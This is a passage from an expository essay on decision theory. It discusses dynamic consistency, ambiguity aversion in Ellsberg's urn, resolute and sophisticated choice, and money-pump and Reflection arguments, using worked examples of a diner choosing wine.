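Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, reached a related conclusion about beliefs. They kept Savage's axioms except the sure-thing principle, which they replaced with dynamic consistency. A person who meets these conditions must act on a single probability for each event and update those probabilities by conditionalization. This conclusion is narrower than Hammond's because it does not require ranking gambles by expected utility. Someone with Allais's preferences violates expected utility but may still have definite probabilities,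 since the number of tickets is known. The conclusion applies directly to people who have no definite probabilities.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are blue or green in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and a bet wins a prize if the ball has the right colour. Suppose a cautious person judges each bet by its worst-case probability, the lowest chance of winning that fits what they know about the urn:

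| Bet | Chance of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or green | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Blue or green | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose someone prefers a bet on red to a bet on blue, but prefers a bet on "blue or green" to a bet on "red or green". Many people have both preferences, although no single set of probabilities fits them. The first preference suggests that red is more likely than blue. Adding green raises the chance of winning each bet by the same amount, so the second preference suggests that blue is more likely than red.

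In a version with an announcement, the person hears after the draw whether the ball is green. They win if it is, and otherwise choose between betting on red and betting on blue. Planning to choose blue amounts to betting on "blue or green", so before the announcement the person prefers that plan, which they value at 2/3, to the plan to choose red, which they value at 1/3.

Then they hear "not green". If the urn holds n blue balls, the chance of red is now 30/(30 + n), which is 1 if there are no blue balls and 1/3 if there are 60. The chance of blue is between 0 and 2/3. The worst cases are 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, so the person now prefers to bet on red and the plan fails.

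The person knows in advance that they will prefer red if the ball isn't green, and that the two plans do equally well if it is. This is an anticipated preference reversal in Elga and Gustafsson's sense, even though the person's tastes haven't changed.

If green had been a losing colour, the same person would have planned to bet on red and kept to that plan. After "not green", the same things can still happen in both situations. Separability therefore requires the same bet in both, but the person earlier preferred to bet on blue if green was a winning colour and on red if it was a losing one.

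Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain the reversal by the fact that the announcement takes away the only chances the person knew, whereas news usually reduces uncertainty. Before the announcement, the chance of "blue or green" was exactly 2/3 and the chance of red was exactly 1/3. Afterwards, the chance of winning with blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of winning with red could be anything from 1/3 to 1.

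### What each school gives up

The main responses to the urn, when green wins, are as follows:

| Response | Plan beforehand | Bet after "not green" | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive choice | Blue | Red | Keeping to the plan |
| Sophisticated choice | Red | Red | The plan ranked highest |
| Resolute choice | Blue | Blue | Separability |
| Bradley and Stefánsson | Red | Red | Reduction |
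| A wider set of probabilities | Red | Red | The known chance of red |
| Expected utility | Whichever of red and blue seems likelier | The same colour | Judging by the worst case |

The sophisticated person knows that they will bet on red and treats "blue or green" as out of reach. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, showed how to characterize this kind of planning entirely by a person's preferences between decision trees, without imagining a game between several selves. But planning this way makes the person averse to free information. Their worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 with the announcement, but would be 2/3 if they could bet on "blue or green" without hearing it. If the value of a prize is proportional to its size, they would accept a prize only slightly more than half as large to avoid hearing the announcement.

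The person Bradley and Stefánsson describe makes the same bets. This person prefers "blue or green" as a single bet but prefers red as a plan to carry out after the announcement, because they know their information will be different by then. They don't regard blue as a better plan that they are too weak to carry out. Bradley and Stefánsson treat Allais's example in the same way. Someone who wants to eliminate risk can do so after hearing that the ticket is not one of the 89, whatever those tickets would have paid, and should plan to take the certain million in both cases. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that this person will sometimes avoid information, and argue that calling this irrational begs the question. Their reply is fair, but the person still has to explain why two arrangements that pay the same amount on every possible ball should have different values.

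Another solution is to keep the worst-case rule and change the set of probabilities it covers. Epstein and Schneider (2003) proved a counterpart of the Bayesian result for people who have a set of probabilities rather than a single one. The set must be "rectangular", which means that any view about how likely each announcement is can be combined with any view about what follows from it. Bastianello and colleagues describe the set as a board of experts and show how to add experts until it becomes rectangular.

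In the urn, the chance of "not green" lies between 1/3 and 1, and so does the chance of red given "not green". A rectangular set includes every combination of the two, so one new expert thinks that the chance of red is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and another thinks that it is 1. The worst case for "blue or green" falls to 0, while for "red or green" it stays at 1/3, so the person plans to bet on red and does. Achieving consistency this way has a serious drawback, because the new experts contradict the known fact that exactly a third of the balls are red.

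Hanany and Klibanoff kept the original set but let how a person updates it depend on the problem. After "not green", for example, the person might consider only urns with at least 30 blue balls. The lowest probability is then 1/2 for blue and 1/3 for red, so the person carries out the plan to bet on blue. If green had been a losing colour, the person would have kept a different selection of urns. This gives up separability too, since the person's beliefs about the urn after the announcement depend on what a green ball would have paid.

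Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, found similar problems in statistics. A regulator might publish a rule for approving drugs and then reject a drug that satisfies it, because the rule no longer looks sensible after the regulator sees the trial data. Lim and Park propose criteria for a decision-maker who can say how likely each set of data is but can't assign probabilities to everything that might explain the data. After seeing the data, this person may judge by the worst case. Beforehand, they value a rule by averaging those worst-case values over the data they might see.

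Suppose the person at the urn gives "green" a 1/3 chance. The plan to bet on red is then worth 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, and the plan to bet on blue is worth 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3. Red is better both before and after the announcement, so the rule is dynamically consistent and satisfies separability. But it values the blue plan at 1/3 even though that plan is known to have a 2/3 chance of winning. This seems acceptable for a regulator whose published rules have to be credible, but the rule ignores a known chance, which is what matters to someone who cares about ambiguity because they like to know their chances.

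### Which principle people violate

In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) ran an experiment on another common violation of expected utility. Someone might prefer £30 for certain to an 80% chance of £45, but prefer a 20% chance of £45 to a 25% chance of £30. The second pair is the first with every chance divided by four. To separate the possible explanations, the experiment tested four principles of dynamic choice with real money. People violated one of them, *timing independence*, which requires a person to make the same choice whether they commit to it before an earlier risk or make it after surviving that risk.

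Hey and Paradiso (1999), in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, asked how much people would pay for different versions of the same problem. They had 40 students at York bid in auctions for the right to play. In one version, the student chose after an initial draw. In another, they had to say before the draw what they would choose after it. The third was a single choice between two gambles with the same overall chances. The average bids were:

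| Gambles | Choose after the draw | Plan before the draw | Single choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of £4, or 24% chance of £12 | £4.51 | £2.42 | £3.92 |
| 60% chance of £4, or 48% chance of £7 | £3.30 | £1.93 | £3.24 |
| 30% chance of £4, or 6% chance of £40 | £7.77 | £4.06 | £6.99 |

Students bid 42% to 48% less when they had to plan than when they could choose after the draw. Hey and Paradiso suggest that people may not know what they will want later, or may like to put decisions off. Neither explains why students valued the single choice nearly as much as choosing later, even though it also required a decision before any draw. The bids also look too high, since the best gamble in the last row pays £2.40 on average and students offered more than three times that to choose after the draw. The differences between versions were large and statistically significant, but they may reflect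 confusion about planning as much as a considered attitude to time.

Laboratory experiments have been more favourable to separability. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) varied what had happened to people before they made a decision and found no evidence that it affected what they chose. *When Allais meets Ulysses*, which gave the same people several versions of each problem, found that violations of reduction and dynamic consistency depended on how large the probabilities were. So people in these experiments seem more willing to abandon a plan than to let lost possibilities influence their choices. In the Rome experiment, however, the largest group was resolute choosers, who violate separability.

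### Machina's mother

Mark Machina argued that people who reject expected utility should not be held to separability, the requirement to value each part of a gamble independently of the others. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), he defended letting past risks affect present choices. Arguments that such people will be inconsistent assume Hammond's consequentialism, which Machina calls "a dynamic version of the very separability that non-expected utility maximizers reject" (quoted in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences*, 1990). Because these people never accepted separability, they have no reason to start following it halfway through a gamble.

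His example is a mother with one treat that she can't divide between her two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. This violates expected utility theory, under which a toss between two equally good outcomes is as good as either one. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then points out that their mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again.

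If only what can still happen matters, Benjamin is right to want another toss. His mother will presumably tell him that he has had his chance, and Bradley and Stefánsson explain why she should. If she tosses once more when Abigail wins the first toss, Benjamin's overall chance of the treat is 3/4 and Abigail's 1/4, so the procedure is unfair. If she tosses again every time, whoever wins, neither child ever gets the treat.

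Bradley and Stefánsson think that the mother has a better reason to let the past count than the person at the urn does. Giving the treat to the winner preserves something of value, the equal chance that each child had. Betting on blue after green has been ruled out preserves nothing comparable, because the chance of winning with green is gone. A person who bets as though that chance still made up for the uncertainty about blue is ignoring what they have learned. This distinction is persuasive, so there may be no single answer to whether lost possibilities matter.

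The philosopher Brian Weatherson would allow fewer exceptions. He defends the principle that when a person faces only one real choice, whatever it is rational to plan to do on reaching that choice must also be rational to do then. The urn is such a case, because the person chooses only if the ball isn't green. "What should I bet on if it isn't green?" does sound like the same question as "It isn't green, so what should I bet on?" Weatherson uses the principle against Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which lets people give extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes. He concedes that violating the principle need not expose anyone to a sure loss.

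People who value gambles as wholes can reply that the person is ranking different things before and after green is ruled out. Beforehand, the gamble includes winning on green, and blue is attractive because it brings the chance of winning to a known 2/3. Afterwards, the person is ranking only what is left of the gamble. This explains how the two rankings can differ without contradiction, but it doesn't give the person a reason to act on the earlier ranking once green is ruled out, which a resolute chooser needs.

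### How finely to describe outcomes

Another response to Machina is that he underdescribed the outcomes. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother ignored the toss". If the mother values fair results at 10 and unfair ones at 8, she tosses once, hands over the treat, and satisfies both expected utility and separability. Bradley and Stefánsson accept either description of the case. They add that the fuller one satisfies separability formally but perhaps not in spirit, because it moves the past into the outcome.

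In the learning case, too, the diner's switch to white wine is coherent only if each outcome includes the dish as well as the wine.

Without some limit, though, the device would make any choices count as coherent. Alex traded his computers in a circle and lost three dollars, but we could say that he ended up with "a C acquired through three trades", which he valued more than "a C owned all along" plus three dollars. In general, if we describe each outcome by the whole path that leads to it, and give the path the person takes a utility of 1 and every other path 0, then the person maximized utility whatever they did.

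John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, which bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because refusing the mountains would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle unless "staying at home after refusing the mountains" counts as a separate outcome. Under Broome's rule, it does count as separate if cowardice is reasonable to care about.

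By this test, the dish belongs in the description of the diner's outcomes, and the fairness of the toss belongs in the description of the mother's. The wine the other restaurant would have served with meat should be left out, unless someone can explain why it should matter to a person eating fish. It is harder to decide whether to include the diner's earlier plan to drink red, because a resolute diner may think it reasonable to care about keeping to a plan, while a diner who follows Hedden will not. Broome's limit therefore doesn't settle the dispute about resoluteness, but it shows that the dispute is about whether caring about this is reasonable. The limit also has the drawback that we must decide which preferences are reasonable before we can say whether a person is coherent, although the theory was supposed to apply to evil people as much as to good ones.

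A more permissive view is that preferences are, strictly speaking, about complete histories of the world, and that preferences about anything less detailed are a convenient approximation. Someone who pays forever to trade around the same cycle of options may simply like that history. An obvious objection is that nobody chooses between complete histories. People have preferences about things like dinners and computers, and a theory that permits any ranking of histories puts almost no constraints on those preferences.

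Defenders of the view can answer that people are indifferent to nearly all the details of a history, so we can group together histories that differ only in those details. A diner who likes white wine at weekends and red on weekdays, and pays a dollar to change a standing order every Saturday and Monday, is buying what they want each day. But suppose that, for next Monday alone, the diner prefers rosé to red, white to rosé and red to white. If they care only about what they drink that day and how much money they have, a trader can charge them for each swap until they are back to the wine they started with, with less money. Arguments from such trades work as long as the trades don't change what the person wants. They usually don't, and where someone claims they do, we can check. If Alex really values a computer more because he traded for it, he should also be willing to pay for pointless trades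 in other shops.

Grouping histories by what the person cares about avoids judging which concerns are reasonable. It also allows odd concerns that Broome would exclude, as long as the person has them consistently.

Neither approach helps the diner in the taste-shift case, because the diner's earlier and later selves rank the same evenings differently, no matter how fully we describe them.

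## Whether a foreseen reversal brings a sure loss, and what that would prove

The diner with the either-way reversal prefers red now but will prefer white whichever dish the waiter announces. In a paper dated January 2026 and forthcoming in the *Journal of Philosophy*, Elga and Gustafsson argue that such a person will pay for something they could have kept for free.

### Paying not to hear the dish

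Suppose the diner has already ordered red, which has a $1 charge. Before announcing the dish, the waiter offers to pour the red at once for another dollar, making the order final. If the diner declines, the waiter will announce the dish and then let the diner swap the red for white, which has no charge.

- **Square:** pay the second dollar, or wait.
  - Pay: red, at a cost of $2.
  - Wait, then a **circle**:
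    - Meat, then a **square**: red at $1, or white.
    - Fish, then a **square**: red at $1, or white.

A sophisticated diner works backwards:

1. After either announcement, the diner will prefer white to red at $1, and will swap.
2. Waiting therefore leads to white, whatever the dish.
3. At the first square, the diner still prefers red to white, even at $2, and so pays.

The diner could have had the same red for $1 by waiting and then declining to swap. Both plans deliver red whatever the kitchen serves, so the diner is a dollar worse off with either meat or fish.

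The original $1 charge deals with ties. A diner who would be indifferent between the two wines after the news might keep a free red, but not one that costs a dollar more than the white. If the diner will strictly prefer white, the waiter can drop this charge and the argument still works.

Elga and Gustafsson make these assumptions about the diner:

| Assumption | Its use in the argument |
|---|---|
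| Preferences are complete and transitive, both before and after the news | The comparisons between red, white and the charges fit together |
| The ranking of full outcomes stays the same | The reversal comes from the news, not from a change of taste |
| The diner prefers anything to a souring of it | The charge breaks a tie in favour of white |
| If the diner prefers red to white, some charge is too small to reverse this | The waiter can find a price that the diner will pay |
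| The diner predicts later choices and takes them into account | The diner sees that waiting leads to white |
| The diner chooses rationally wherever they can arrive without an irrational choice | The diner really would swap |
| The diner knows all of this, and the whole tree | The waiter isn't exploiting ignorance |

The argument also depends on the assumption that the diner will choose at each square according to the preferences they have there. A resolute diner would wait, decline the swap and save the dollar.

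The assumption about rational choice is weaker than the usual one, because the diner never has to predict what they would do after a mistake. Suppose waiting is rational. The diner then reaches the later squares without having made a mistake, chooses rationally there and gets white. But the diner prefers red at $2 to white, so waiting was irrational. This contradiction shows that the diner should pay.

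Naive diners escape this trap. They wait, planning to keep the red, and then swap it for white, which is not a souring of anything they could have had. To exploit them, Elga and Gustafsson use different offers. Suppose the diner starts with an order for white that comes with free olives:

1. Before the announcement, the waiter offers to replace the white and the olives with red at $1. A naive diner accepts, planning to keep the red. A myopic diner accepts too, because red at $1 looks better and they don't think about later offers.
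2. After the announcement, the waiter offers to replace the red with white, without olives. The diner now prefers white and accepts.

Either diner ends up with the original wine and no olives. This version also assumes that some extra is so small that white with the extra is still worse than red. A sophisticated diner would keep the olives, so the waiter has to know which kind of diner he is serving. This knowledge gives him no unfair advantage if the diners also know which kind they are.

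### Why ambiguity leads to reversals

Elga and Gustafsson also prove that people who care about ambiguity have such reversals. Their proof assumes less about the person than the urn example, which used a worst-case rule.

Suppose a new restaurant serves either fish or meat, and nobody has any idea how likely each is. A diner considers four bets, each with a bottle to take home as the prize. The diner prefers betting that a fair coin will land heads to betting on fish, and prefers betting on tails to betting on meat. Both times, the diner chooses the bet with known odds.

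The waiter looks at the coin and the dish. He will say "match" if they are heads and fish or tails and meat, and "mismatch" otherwise. After "match", the bets on heads and fish win in exactly the same cases, so they are equally good, and so are the bets on tails and meat. After "mismatch", a bet on fish wins exactly when a bet on tails does, and a bet on meat wins exactly when a bet on heads does. There are then two possibilities:

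- If the diner would prefer tails to heads after "mismatch", they would also prefer fish to heads. Fish is then at least as good as heads after either announcement, though the diner started out preferring heads.
- If the diner would not prefer tails to heads after "mismatch", then meat is at least as good as tails. It is also at least as good after "match", though the diner started out preferring tails.

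So there is a reversal in either case. The proof doesn't require the diner to represent unknown odds in any particular way, so it applies to many theories of ambiguity, including ones nobody has proposed yet. It also covers people who seek ambiguity, because we can swap the roles of the coin and the dish.

The proof relies on separability after learning, which Elga and Gustafsson call Learning Elimination. Once the waiter has said "mismatch", the diner must ignore what each bet would have paid after "match". Someone who lets lost possibilities affect their choices, as Hanany and Klibanoff's updating rules allow, can reject this step. But many theories that permit ambiguity aversion include it, and Elga and Gustafsson defend it intuitively by pointing out that if you know the winning lottery number is 5 or 18, you can compare two tickets by what they pay on 5 and 18.

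The result contradicts Ellsberg, who denied that ambiguity-averse people would be "throwing away utility". It also shows that sophisticated choice protects them less than the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein claimed in 2009. It does not apply to people who consider ambiguity only to break exact ties, since they would never pay to avoid it.

### The same offers in the learning case

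The original diner, who maximizes expected utility, reacts differently to the waiter's offers. Suppose that each dollar is worth 0.1 to this diner. Paying the second dollar gives red at $2, worth 7.6 − 0.2 = 7.4. A diner who waits will keep the red after "meat" and swap it for white after "fish", which is worth 0.7 × 9.9 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.33. Without the charges, waiting would be worth 9.4 and paying for red 7.6. The diner therefore chooses to wait, is glad to hear the news, and loses nothing.

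The offers with the olives can leave the diner slightly worse off. If the olives are also worth 0.1, keeping them with the white has an expected value of 5.3, and accepting the red again has an expected value of 9.33, so the diner accepts. On fish evenings the diner will end up with white and no olives, like the naive diner, but on the other 70% of evenings the diner has red with meat, worth 9.9 instead of 4.1. This is an ordinary risk with a good expected return, and the waiter cannot guarantee himself a profit.

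So it does no harm to switch wines after some announcements and not others, as long as the switch was part of the plan the diner preferred beforehand. The diner who treats a waiter with 60% accuracy as infallible switches to white only after "fish", yet would pay up to 0.6 to order before the waiter speaks, even though ignoring him would be free.

The reversal here appears only when we compare plans instead of wines. Beforehand, the diner prefers "red regardless", worth 7.6, to "follow the waiter", worth 7.0. After "fish", they prefer "follow the waiter". After "meat", they are indifferent, because both plans give them red. So after either announcement they no longer prefer "red regardless", which is enough to meet Elga and Gustafsson's definition.

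### When paying looks like prudence

The diner in the taste-shift case who pays 0.5 to order ahead also buys a soured version of something available for free in the decision tree, at least if the later self dislikes the fee too. Elga and Gustafsson's argument excludes this case only by assuming that the ranking of outcomes stays fixed.

Yet the diner seems prudent, like the worker who signs up for automatic pension deposits. We could say the same of the either-way diner, who also makes the best of a choice they know is coming. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives a good reply. The payment may well be sensible given the person's preferences, but the argument is against the preferences that make it sensible. Alex, for example, has circular preferences, so he can't rely on himself to keep the computer he owns.

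This answer also works against the either-way diner, whose trouble comes from how they respond to news. They may already prefer white both supposing the meal is meat and supposing it is fish, which makes their present preference for red hard to understand. Or they may prefer red under one of those suppositions but expect to drop that preference if they learn the supposition is true. Both look like mistakes, at least if we accept separability.

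The mistake is harder to find in the taste-shift case. The diner's rankings before and after the shift are each fine on their own, and the diner receives no new information to misinterpret. Gustafsson's book holds preferences fixed throughout each decision tree, so its arguments don't show that a person's rankings at different times must agree. To call the diner irrational, we would need some reason other than the payment to think that a person's tastes should stay the same.

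A comparison in *Money Pump with Foresight* supports this. Suppose a married couple share their money but make some purchases separately. The wife prefers white to red and red to rosé, and the husband prefers rosé to white. A trader can charge her to swap their red for white, charge him to swap the white for rosé, and charge her again to swap the rosé for red. They have then paid three fees to end up with the wine they started with, though neither has cyclic preferences or has misunderstood anything. Rabinowicz thinks one person's earlier and later selves are in much the same position. Better integration would save the two selves money, but rationality doesn't require it of either.

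### A pump that foresight doesn't stop

Alex's case is different because his preferences are cyclic at every moment. He prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A, and he starts with C. If each trade depends on his accepting the one before, looking ahead saves him:

1. At the last trade, he would give up A for C.
2. At the second trade, he therefore faces a choice between keeping B after one payment and ending up with C after three. He prefers B and refuses.
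3. At the first trade, he expects to end up with B. He prefers B to C, so he pays a dollar and then stops.

Rabinowicz showed in 1997 that a more persistent trader could still exploit Alex. This trader makes three offers in all and repeats any offer Alex refuses. Alex always accepts the last offer, because it gets him a computer he prefers to the one he has. Refusing an earlier offer therefore only reduces the number of trades by one and leaves him with the computer one step back in the cycle.

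| Offer | Trades already made | If he accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | One | C, $3 poorer | A, $2 poorer |
| Second | None | A, $2 poorer | B, $1 poorer |
| First | None | C, $3 poorer | A, $2 poorer |

In every row, Alex prefers the result of accepting. So he makes all three trades and ends up with his own computer and $3 less, even though he foresaw this outcome. Rabinowicz proved that the method works for a cycle of any length and any number of rounds, as long as the payments never outweigh Alex's preferences between the computers.

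One weakness is that Alex has to predict what he would do after refusing the first offer. By his own reasoning, refusing would be irrational, and someone who has just chosen irrationally might do so again. *Money-Pump Arguments* avoids the problem by asking for the payment first. Alex can pay a dollar to keep C and end the trading. If he declines, he can take A, and if he declines that too, he chooses between B and C. He would choose B over C at the end, so he would take A before that, so he pays the dollar to keep C. This tree has the same shape as the either-way diner's, where paying also ends the sequence of choices.

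But being open to exploitation is a drawback of having certain preferences, and there might still be good grounds for having them. *Money Pump with Foresight* describes how sensible comparisons can produce a cycle. Suppose a diner prefers whichever of two wines is better on at least two of three criteria. From best to worst, the wines rank red, white, rosé for taste; rosé, red, white for price; and white, rosé, red for suiting the food. The diner then prefers red to white, white to rosé, and rosé to red. Rabinowicz claims that the lost dollars don't settle whether such cyclic preferences are rational, and that a critic has to examine the grounds for them. He doesn't argue that they are rational.

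### Deciding one offer at a time

Everyone exploited in the examples so far makes a series of separate decisions. Rabinowicz argues in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books* that exploitation requires this, even when all the offers arrive together. Suppose a diner assigns a probability of 1/2 to beef and 1/2 to lamb, but only 3/4 to "beef or lamb". A bookmaker sells the diner $20 bets on beef and on lamb for $10 each, and buys from the diner a $20 bet on "beef or lamb" for $15. The diner considers each price fair but loses $5 whatever the kitchen serves. Anyone who considered the three bets together would refuse them.

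Rabinowicz concludes that these arguments show only that if people want to make their decisions one at a time, they had better meet the conditions that make doing so safe. Considering all the decisions together takes effort and is especially hard when some of the choices lie in the future. He therefore thinks that money pumps spread over time give people a stronger practical reason to meet the conditions than bets offered all at once do.

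The philosopher Isaac Levi held nearly the opposite view. He accepted the argument from simultaneous bets, because the person could have refused them all and been better off in every case. But he rejected arguments from bets over time. At the first offer, Alex can't choose to refuse all three, because he doesn't control what he will do later, so he never passes up a better option. Levi compared Alex's losses to a tax on having cyclic preferences. Hedden made a similar point about the Russian nobleman.

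Rabinowicz replies that we can suppose Alex could settle the whole series at the start but never thinks to. The better option is then available to him, just as it is to the diner with three simultaneous bets. This is a fair reply to Levi's claim that the two kinds of argument differ in principle, but it means that what a loss shows about someone depends on whether they could have settled their choices at the start. The taste-shift diner who pays 0.5, for example, has neglected a better option only if a resolution to drink red would have held.

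### Foreseeing a change and choosing one

Similar losses threaten people who expect their beliefs to change for bad reasons. Van Fraassen's Reflection principle requires people to trust their later probabilities, and he defended it with a betting argument. Maher gives a simple version, which we can adapt to the diner who expects to feel fit to drive after a fourth glass. While sober, the diner is sure that this would be false, and thinks there is a 50% chance of drinking that much tonight. A bookmaker offers one bet now and another after the fourth glass:

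| | Bet offered now | Bet offered later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four glasses, and fit to drive | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Four glasses, and unfit to drive | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Fewer glasses | −1 | No bet | −1 |

The sober diner gives the bet offered now an expected value of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. After four glasses, the other bet looks to the diner like a certain gain of 1. A diner who takes both bets loses 1 whatever happens.

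Maher objected that a person offered Lewis's bets would foresee the later one and refuse the earlier one, and this objection applies here too. Skyrms's response, which Rabinowicz adopts, is to assume a persistent bookmaker, who offers the later bet even if the diner refuses the earlier one. Refusing then carries a 50% chance of losing 3, for an expected loss of 1.5, while taking the earlier bet leads to a certain loss of 1. The diner therefore does best to accept a sure loss, even though they are right not to trust their drunken self, so a sure loss alone can't prove that someone is irrational.

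Rabinowicz admits that this comparison doesn't fit Alex very well. The drinker expects their judgment to get worse, whereas Alex expects his preferences to stay the same. The comparison fits the taste-shift diner better, because the diner does expect a change, though not necessarily for the worse.

Maher distinguishes *foreseeing* a change that violates Reflection from *choosing* one. In one example, you can bet on a coin toss, winning $1 if you are right and losing $2 if you are wrong. A free, harmless drug would make you certain of heads or certain of tails, regardless of how the coin would land. If you took it, you would bet confidently and lose 50 cents on average. You may rationally expect someone to slip you the drug, but you shouldn't take it yourself.

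He proved a general result. Suppose you can choose between an act that might cause such a change and one that would cause only changes that satisfy Reflection. The safer act is at least as good if:

- both acts matter only through their effect on what you choose later;
- you would learn at least as much about the relevant facts from the safer act;
- neither act influences those facts, or is evidence about anything that it doesn't cause.

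Without these conditions, it can be sensible to choose the change. Maher imagines a magician called Persi, who has a 90% chance of knowing how the coin will land but is so persuasive that you would become certain of whatever he told you. Your certainty would be excessive, but Maher puts your expected gain from asking him at 70 cents. (He counts Persi as wrong whenever he doesn't know. If we allow for lucky guesses, as Briggs does, Persi is right 95% of the time and the gain is 85 cents.)

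The distinction carries over fairly well to tastes. Suppose the diner's taste would shift towards white only if they accepted a free tasting before dinner. Without the tasting, they can expect free red, which they now value at 8. With it, they can expect either white, which they now value at 6, or red with the fee, at 7.5. A diner who judges by their present tastes should refuse the tasting, just as Hammond's potential addict should never try the drug. But if the shift will happen anyway, the diner does nothing wrong by foreseeing it and paying the fee.

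Beliefs differ from tastes mainly because they can be checked against the facts. The drug leaves you no better at predicting the coin, but the tasting might teach the diner to enjoy something they had been missing. Maher's theorem excludes changes that are valuable in themselves, and with tastes those are often the interesting cases.

### What a sure loss reveals about a person

Briggs holds that the sure loss from violating Reflection reveals only *self-doubt*, a suspicion that one is incoherent, which may be justified. On this view, Reflection applies in full only to people who are certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence. Others should correct for the error they expect. For example, someone who knows they would be certain of heads after hearing it from Persi should now give heads a probability of 0.95, conditional on becoming certain in this way.

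The sophisticated diner's fee is a similar precaution, though the diner needn't think their later taste is an error. They only have to know that they will act on it.

Whether a person faces a sure loss can also depend on what the bookmaker is allowed to do. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst 2024) describes someone who will become certain of heads if a fair coin lands heads but will stay at 50% if it lands tails. Their present probability for heads is 0.5, but their expected later probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Suppose this person posts a price each day at which they will buy or sell bets that pay $1 on heads. A bookmaker buys one bet from them today for 50 cents and, if the price is still 50 cents tomorrow, sells them two. He makes 50 cents however the coin lands.

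The person could avoid this by noticing their own price, because if they are still unsure tomorrow, the coin must have landed tails. Zollman and Dorst examine three sets of betting rules. Under each, people who know their own probabilities but violate Reflection face a sure loss. People who don't know their own probabilities can avoid the loss if the bookmaker has to fix all his offers in advance. If he can react to what they do, they can also avoid it by learning from their own behavior, but they then soon stop violating Reflection.

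Zollman and Dorst leave open which rules give the right test of coherence, especially for people who don't reliably act on their probabilities. Elga and Gustafsson avoid this difficulty by assuming that the diner knows all their present and future preferences. This assumption is a reasonable simplification, but few real diners would satisfy it.

### Who is safe from money pumps

Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that their argument requires someone to show that suitable preferences are safe from money pumps. If every possible set of preferences were open to some money pump, being exploitable would not be a special fault of people who care about ambiguity. They say that someone would also have to answer the many objections to treating exploitability as a sign of irrationality.

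Skyrms's theorem shows that bets can't guarantee a loss for people who conditionalize when they will learn exactly one of a list of facts. The earlier proof of dynamic consistency gives a similar result for finite decision trees. Suppose the diner maximizes expected utility, keeps the same utilities and conditionalizes, and that the diner's choices don't affect the probability of the news. The diner will then carry out a plan with the highest expected utility in the tree. A plan that is certain to deliver a soured version of another plan has a lower expected utility than the other, so the diner never follows it.

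This argument doesn't cover endless trees. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a trader who never stops offering a person more money. The person can stop at any time and keep what they have, but if they never stop, they must return it all and pay a fee. Each offer looks worth accepting, but Gustafsson argues that a person with foresight can't be rationally required to accept them all, because they would then foresee the loss and refuse the first offer.

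The person still has to pass up some money, since wherever they stop, they could have had more by stopping later. If passing up a sure gain were a sign of irrationality, anyone who prefers more money to less would count as irrational in such a case. Gustafsson therefore treats only paying for what one could have kept for free as a sign of irrationality. He only sketches how the person should choose in these endless cases.

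Neither result protects a person whose ranking of outcomes will change. Kreps's diner is safe because their ranking of full outcomes stays the same. But if a sophisticated diner judges by today's taste and is certain it will change, a restaurant that knows this can set a fee low enough that the diner will pay it.
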